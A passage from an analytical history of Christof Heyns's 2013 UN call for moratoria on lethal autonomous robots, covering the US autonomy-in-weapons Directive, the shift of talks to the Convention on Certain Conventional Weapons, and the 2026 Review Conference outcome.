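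These readings largely agree about the procedure but differ over whether senior approval was an exception to a prohibition or an ordinary step in acquiring a weapon. For the comparison with paragraph 113, this matters less than who could end the restriction. Heyns left that to an agreement among states, whereas under the Directive three officials in one department could lift the limits for a particular weapon whenever they were satisfied with it. Heyns also wanted testing and transfers to stop, but the Directive required testing and allowed foreign sales with the usual approvals. It did not apply to the CIA, and it was due to expire after ten years at most, whether or not states had agreed on anything. The Directive was a licensing system, and Heyns was wrong to present it as a version of the moratorium he wanted.

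The Directive may nevertheless have restrained the Pentagon more than its wording required. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and Breaking Defense (2023) still found it unclear whether any had gone through it. A former official from the office that later rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. If that misunderstanding discouraged them from proposing such weapons, the Directive worked a little like a moratorium. A simpler explanation is that nobody had a weapon ready that needed the review. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

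The Pentagon reissued the Directive in January 2023. Its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged, but the new version turned a vague review into a clear procedure. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the new version was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. His account suggests that the reissue did not renew a moratorium.

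As of March 2026, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a covered weapon both before development and before fielding, according to Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary may waive the whole senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has added a notification requirement since 2023. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense must tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

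In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) identified the order as a national security memorandum of 5 June. He worried that a hurried revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing and leave commanders less room for judgement. The Pentagon had 90 days (DefenseScoop, 2026), and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. People still disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing terms.

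Heyns's hope that the Directive would inspire moratoria abroad had a weak basis, because one government controlled the policy and no other state had any say in it. That government wrote the policy, could waive it in particular cases and could order a new version within three months.

### The panel and the 2014 resolution

The High Level Panel had more support in the debate than the moratorium. Sierra Leone, Brazil and Switzerland backed the panel. Austria found the idea interesting but thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong body to set it up, and Germany asked for great care in drafting its mandate. France questioned whether the panel was needed. Several governments, including the United States and Britain, wanted to move the discussion to a different forum.

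The panel Heyns had asked for does not appear to have met. The Council's next resolution on unlawful killings did not invite the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene it. Heyns listed what UN bodies had done in the intervening year in his report of 1 April 2014, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) reproduces in part. He mentioned the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the Office for Disarmament Affairs, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but not the panel, whose report would have been due at about that time. The research institute had begun a separate expert process, in which Heyns took part. Without the panel, nobody had the task of proposing, within a year, the framework on which the end of the moratorium depended.

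Campaigners had placed their hopes in Sweden, which traditionally drafted the Council's resolutions on unlawful killings and promised a new one for 2014. Wareham expected it to include paragraphs on Heyns's recommendations. Sweden's delegate had spoken only of paragraphs "on the substance of the issue", and that part of the speech was about unlawful killing in general.

On 26 June 2014, the UN Human Rights Council adopted *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* without a vote. The resolution mentions LARs in only one paragraph. The Council noted "with appreciation" three of Heyns's reports, on journalists, on LARs and on killings by police, and invited states to give "due consideration" to his conclusions and recommendations. It extended his mandate for three years but did not make the call for moratoria that he had requested in paragraph 113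 of his report on LARs. At most, the Council brought his recommendations to the attention of governments, without obliging them to act.

By then Heyns was asking less of the Council. In the April report he asked it only to keep the subject on its agenda, particularly the rights to life and dignity, and to make its views known in the disarmament talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) reported that he repeated the call for moratoria in the April report. The report's section on autonomous weapons contains no such call, so he may have made it when he addressed the Council on 12 June. Brazil, Pakistan and the Islamic group agreed that the Council should stay involved. In Reaching Critical Will's account of the debate, no state took up the call for a moratorium.

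### The smaller recommendations

States more easily accepted the recommendations that required little of them. One was to declare that they would follow both international humanitarian law (IHL) and international human rights law (IHRL). In the 2013 debate, the United States affirmed its commitment to the law of war, and Britain affirmed its commitment to the Geneva Conventions. Both were already bound by IHL, and neither made the same commitment to IHRL, which is stricter.

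On transparency, Germany proposed that states include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and Russia stressed openness in all aspects of development. The United States had published its Directive, which came close to the minimum disclosure Heyns had set. But DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the new reviews and got little in reply. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon in 2023 to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers. The later duty to notify Congress informs some legislators about waivers, but not other countries.

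The European Union and the Latin American and Caribbean group did not support the moratoria, and the Islamic group only asked whether they would be enough. In the weeks before the debate, campaign groups did what Heyns had asked of them by writing to foreign ministers, publishing a summary of the report and briefing diplomats in Geneva. About 60 people came to their event on 28 May.

### Weapons in use since 2013

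Without moratoria, governments kept developing autonomy in weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* names missile defences, armed drones and loitering munitions as weapons that have had some degree of autonomy for years. A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. The clinic adds that such weapons have been limited in what they target and in how long and where they operate. Possessing a weapon with an autonomous mode is therefore weak evidence that anyone has used it to kill a person no human had selected.

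The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that government-allied forces had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. Such a weapon would meet Heyns's definition. But the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed anyone by itself, so its report is evidence only that someone used the weapon in battle.

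In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes approved a strike after about 20 seconds. The army disputed this description of how it chose targets. Lavender proposed targets but was not a weapon, and even on the magazine's account a person authorised each attack, so the moratorium would not have covered it. But its reported use raises the problem that Heyns saw in human supervision, because a person with 20 seconds and no independent information can do little more than agree.

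The war in Ukraine gave armies a practical reason to want more autonomy in their weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and the former Pentagon official in War on the Rocks argued that this made AI-enabled weapons necessary. Heyns had predicted in 2013 that governments would give up their restraint once the machines offered a military advantage. In the United States, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's name does not show that its drones choose their own targets, and many drones still have human pilots.

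### Later calls for a moratorium

Later supporters of a moratorium mostly saw it as a stopgap on the way to a treaty. In June 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged states to work for a ban on development, production and use, or to adopt Heyns's moratorium as an interim measure. The Holy See has since called at the United Nations for a moratorium while states negotiate binding rules. Both proposals differ from Heyns's, which did not commit states to a treaty after the pause.

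A state that had declared Heyns's moratorium in 2013 would probably still be observing it, because there are still no binding rules. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without producing any, and humanitarian groups warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

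## How the question moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks that ended without binding rules in November 2026 were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 15 November 2013, less than six months after Heyns addressed the Human Rights Council, its parties agreed to discuss what they called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term that means roughly the same as Heyns's LARs. Heyns's report helped bring about the talks, partly because several governments reacted to it by asking for a different forum.

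### The dispute over the forum

France and Brazil were the only states to name the CCW as a venue on 30 May 2013. France wanted the CCW to take up the whole subject, arguing that it would bring together the necessary legal, technical and military expertise and the states whose participation could make new rules universal. Brazil suggested the CCW only for talks on future rules, "without prejudice" to the Council's own work on the subject. Wareham (2014) wrote in *Report on Activities* that Pakistan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had also called for the CCW. But none of the four did so in the transcripts Wareham published a year earlier. Pakistan mentioned the Convention only to cite its ban on blinding lasers.

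Britain wanted the subject moved. Its delegate told the Council that other bodies had more suitable mandates, but did not name one. The European Union preferred the UN's arms control bodies and asked Heyns which ones he would suggest. The United States thought the subject went beyond the Council's "core expertise". It wanted a forum that specialised in international humanitarian law and included the states that were building autonomy into their weapons or considering it. Austria objected only to the Council setting up a panel, and looked forward to discussions in several forums.

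These governments' position was reasonable, since distinction and proportionality are rules of IHL and applying them to a new weapon takes military and technical knowledge. But Heyns was also worried about uses away from the battlefield, which a forum on the law of war was poorly suited to discuss. Sierra Leone wanted to examine the technology "under a human rights lens", and the Islamic group expected the debate to continue in the Council.

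Heyns wanted both human rights and disarmament bodies involved. In April 2014, when the move to the CCW was already under way, he was still asking the Council to stay engaged. Angela Kane, then the UN's high representative for disarmament, also did not choose between the two in May 2013. In a statement that a colleague read to the Council, she called for action in the "appropriate United Nations forums" and listed human rights law among the fields concerned. She also cited the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as evidence that states can act before a weapon has fully emerged.

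### The mandate of November 2013

In October, according to Wareham, sixteen states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported taking the subject to the CCW. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed there that "an appropriate disarmament forum" discuss it. He was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, so he could consult the parties informally and draft a text himself. Gandenberger (2013) reported in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* that Simon-Michel proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on Monday 11 November. The parties adopted the proposal that Friday and added a fourth day.

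Under the mandate, the chair would convene experts from 13 to 16 May 2014 to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". They would do so "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", a phrase India had requested. The chair would then report on the discussions "under his own responsibility", so the participants did not have to reach agreement.

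States disagreed over whether the mandate should refer to "emerging" technologies. Cuba wanted to delete the reference, but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success. A mandate about emerging technologies made it easier for states with existing systems, such as Aegis and Patriot, to join the talks without calling those weapons into question.

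### The first meeting

Eighty-six governments attended the meeting in May 2014. Outside experts opened the sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions, and Heyns gave one of the legal presentations. Wareham identified "meaningful human control" over attacks as the main point of agreement, though the United States spoke of "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. The Czech Republic argued that machines that outperformed people could reduce deaths on the battlefield.

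Participants also discussed Heyns's idea of a pause. Austria proposed that states freeze existing programmes and start no new ones, according to Boulanin and Grip's chapter *Humanitarian arms control*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Spain thought this premature until states had agreed on what a moratorium would cover. Arkin, who also spoke at the meeting, instead supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions. France opposed the proposal because it would hamper civilian research that uses the same technology. Heyns had left research off his list of activities to suspend, but Austria wanted to suspend development as well as testing, which made its proposal more vulnerable to the French objection. Israel and the United States did not comment on Austria's proposal.

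In November 2014 the parties agreed to hold a second informal meeting, though Russia questioned "the wisdom of continuing". They did not adopt a moratorium.

### Whether the report launched the talks

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, writes in its timeline of the CCW's work that the parties took their 2013 decision "following a report by" Heyns. The phrase could mean that they acted because of the report or merely after it.

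The dates of governments' first statements suggest that Heyns's report influenced the move to the CCW. Wareham lists 44 states that first spoke publicly about these weapons in 2013. Twenty of them, counting Argentina, which spoke for its region, did so in the debate on the report, nine in October and fifteen in November. The debate therefore gave many governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, their first occasion to take a public position, and France used it to name the CCW. In November, Brazil and a few other delegations referred to the report when they discussed the mandate.

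Kane's recollections also support the claim, but she may have confused two of Heyns's reports. In Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), she wrote that she met Heyns shortly after his report came out. She then raised it repeatedly with governments, hoping to move the discussion from the General Assembly's human rights committee to the First Committee. She said the support of the sixteen states followed. Kane was in a good position to know, but the report she described was about armed drones and answered a request from the General Assembly, and Heyns wrote about drones for the Assembly later in 2013. Her account is good evidence that his work reached disarmament officials, but weak evidence that the report on LARs influenced them. The University of Pretoria credited him in the headline of a 2014 article, but a university has an interest in praising its own professor.

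Campaigners also had a stake in how these events were told. Wareham's account of the November decision began with the publication of *Losing Humanity* a year earlier and the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of Heyns's report. Heyns consulted its members while writing the report, and they advised him several times. They then lobbied governments to accept his recommendations, met UN disarmament staff two days before the Council debate, and spoke at the CCW in November.

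The US Directive of 2012 probably mattered less. It may have made American officials more willing to talk by giving them a policy to defend, but neither Gandenberger nor Wareham mentions it when describing how the parties reached their decision.

France's part is the best documented. A French ambassador consulted the parties, wrote the proposal and chaired both the meeting that adopted it and the experts' meeting that followed. His government had preferred the CCW since its first public statement on the subject, and offered it as an alternative to the process Heyns had requested. It is impossible to tell whether France would have acted without the Council debate, or whether campaigners would have found another sponsor a year or two later. The evidence supports the view that Heyns's report sped up the talks by prompting governments to respond, but not that the talks would never have happened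 without him.

### What changed in the move

The CCW parties had agreed only to a discussion. They had not asked anyone to draft a framework, as Heyns's panel would have done within a year, or suspended anything in the meantime, so a government could attend every session while continuing to develop the weapons.

The move also changed how decisions were made. The Human Rights Council can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the CCW parties act by consensus, which in practice allows any one of them to block a decision. Kane thought this was clearly important to governments. She predicted in 2018 that opponents of a treaty would resist moving the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority could outvote them. A party can also block procedural decisions. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would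 confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally.

The same rule probably made the talks possible. Israel and the United States supported the 2013 mandate, and Russia did not block it. All three could accept a discussion more easily knowing they could stop it from producing a treaty.

Killing outside armed conflict also received less attention, since the CCW regulates weapons used in war. In May 2014 Ireland still raised the possible use of autonomous weapons by police, and Human Rights Watch asked whether they were compatible with human rights law. According to Boulanin and Grip, Sierra Leone, which had endorsed Heyns's moratorium, suggested in November 2014 that the parties consider a hybrid forum for disarmament and human rights. The CCW remained the main venue. By December 2025 the negotiators still had not settled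 how far to tie their definition to the Convention. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is close to Heyns's, describing a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target", but it opens with a bracketed phrase, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". If the phrase stays, a police robot used in peacetime could meet the rest of the definition and still fall outside the rules.

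Heyns worked with the CCW without giving up on the Human Rights Council. His demands changed more than his choice of forum. By 2017 he had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition of weapons without meaningful human control. Many CCW delegations had converged on the idea of meaningful human control. Unlike the pause, the prohibition did not depend on what engineers might discover. It did not cover every LAR, because some weapons that select their own targets might still leave a person in sufficient control.

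### Twelve years of talks

After two more informal meetings, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all parties. It first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled because some parties had not paid their dues. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. The group's task then grew slowly. In 2021 the parties told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group also agreed in 2023 that autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL must not be used, which adds little to IHL itself. Meanwhile, the General Assembly passed resolutions on the subject by large majorities. The vote in 2024 was 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia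 against. In December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) passed by 164 votes to six.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The text had been "significantly watered down" by then, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), although a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. The parties would decide what to do next at their Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November.

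Two proposals preceded the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and have a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

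Løvold reports that on 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations on an instrument. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, but his total is close to those the UN recorded for the two previous resolutions. Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had not been among the three opponents in 2024. Russia and the United States preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

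Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the parties had to agree on every word, and Løvold (2026) described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened. By Thursday evening the draft contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the delegates considered a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the mandate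 was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold blamed both the United States and Russia for weakening the draft, though the objections he reported from the final night were Russian. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms the verb "elaborate" and the main result. The parties extended the talks for two years, through 2027 and 2028, without committing to binding rules. They also missed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that they had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, who now holds Kane's former post, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full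 or half empty.

The earlier mandates partly support Nakamitsu's view, because each task is larger, on paper, than the one before. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and from 2027 it is to elaborate an instrument. But an instrument may be either a protocol that binds the states that ratify it or a set of non-binding guidelines. The parties left that choice open, and a later CCW meeting would have to adopt any protocol by consensus. Russia and the United States can therefore take part in the drafting for two years and still refuse a binding result.

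Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. A majority could do so through the General Assembly or at a separate conference, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. For example, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions had 89 parties by January 2015, but all the main producers and users of the weapons had stayed out, as Boulanin and Grip noted.
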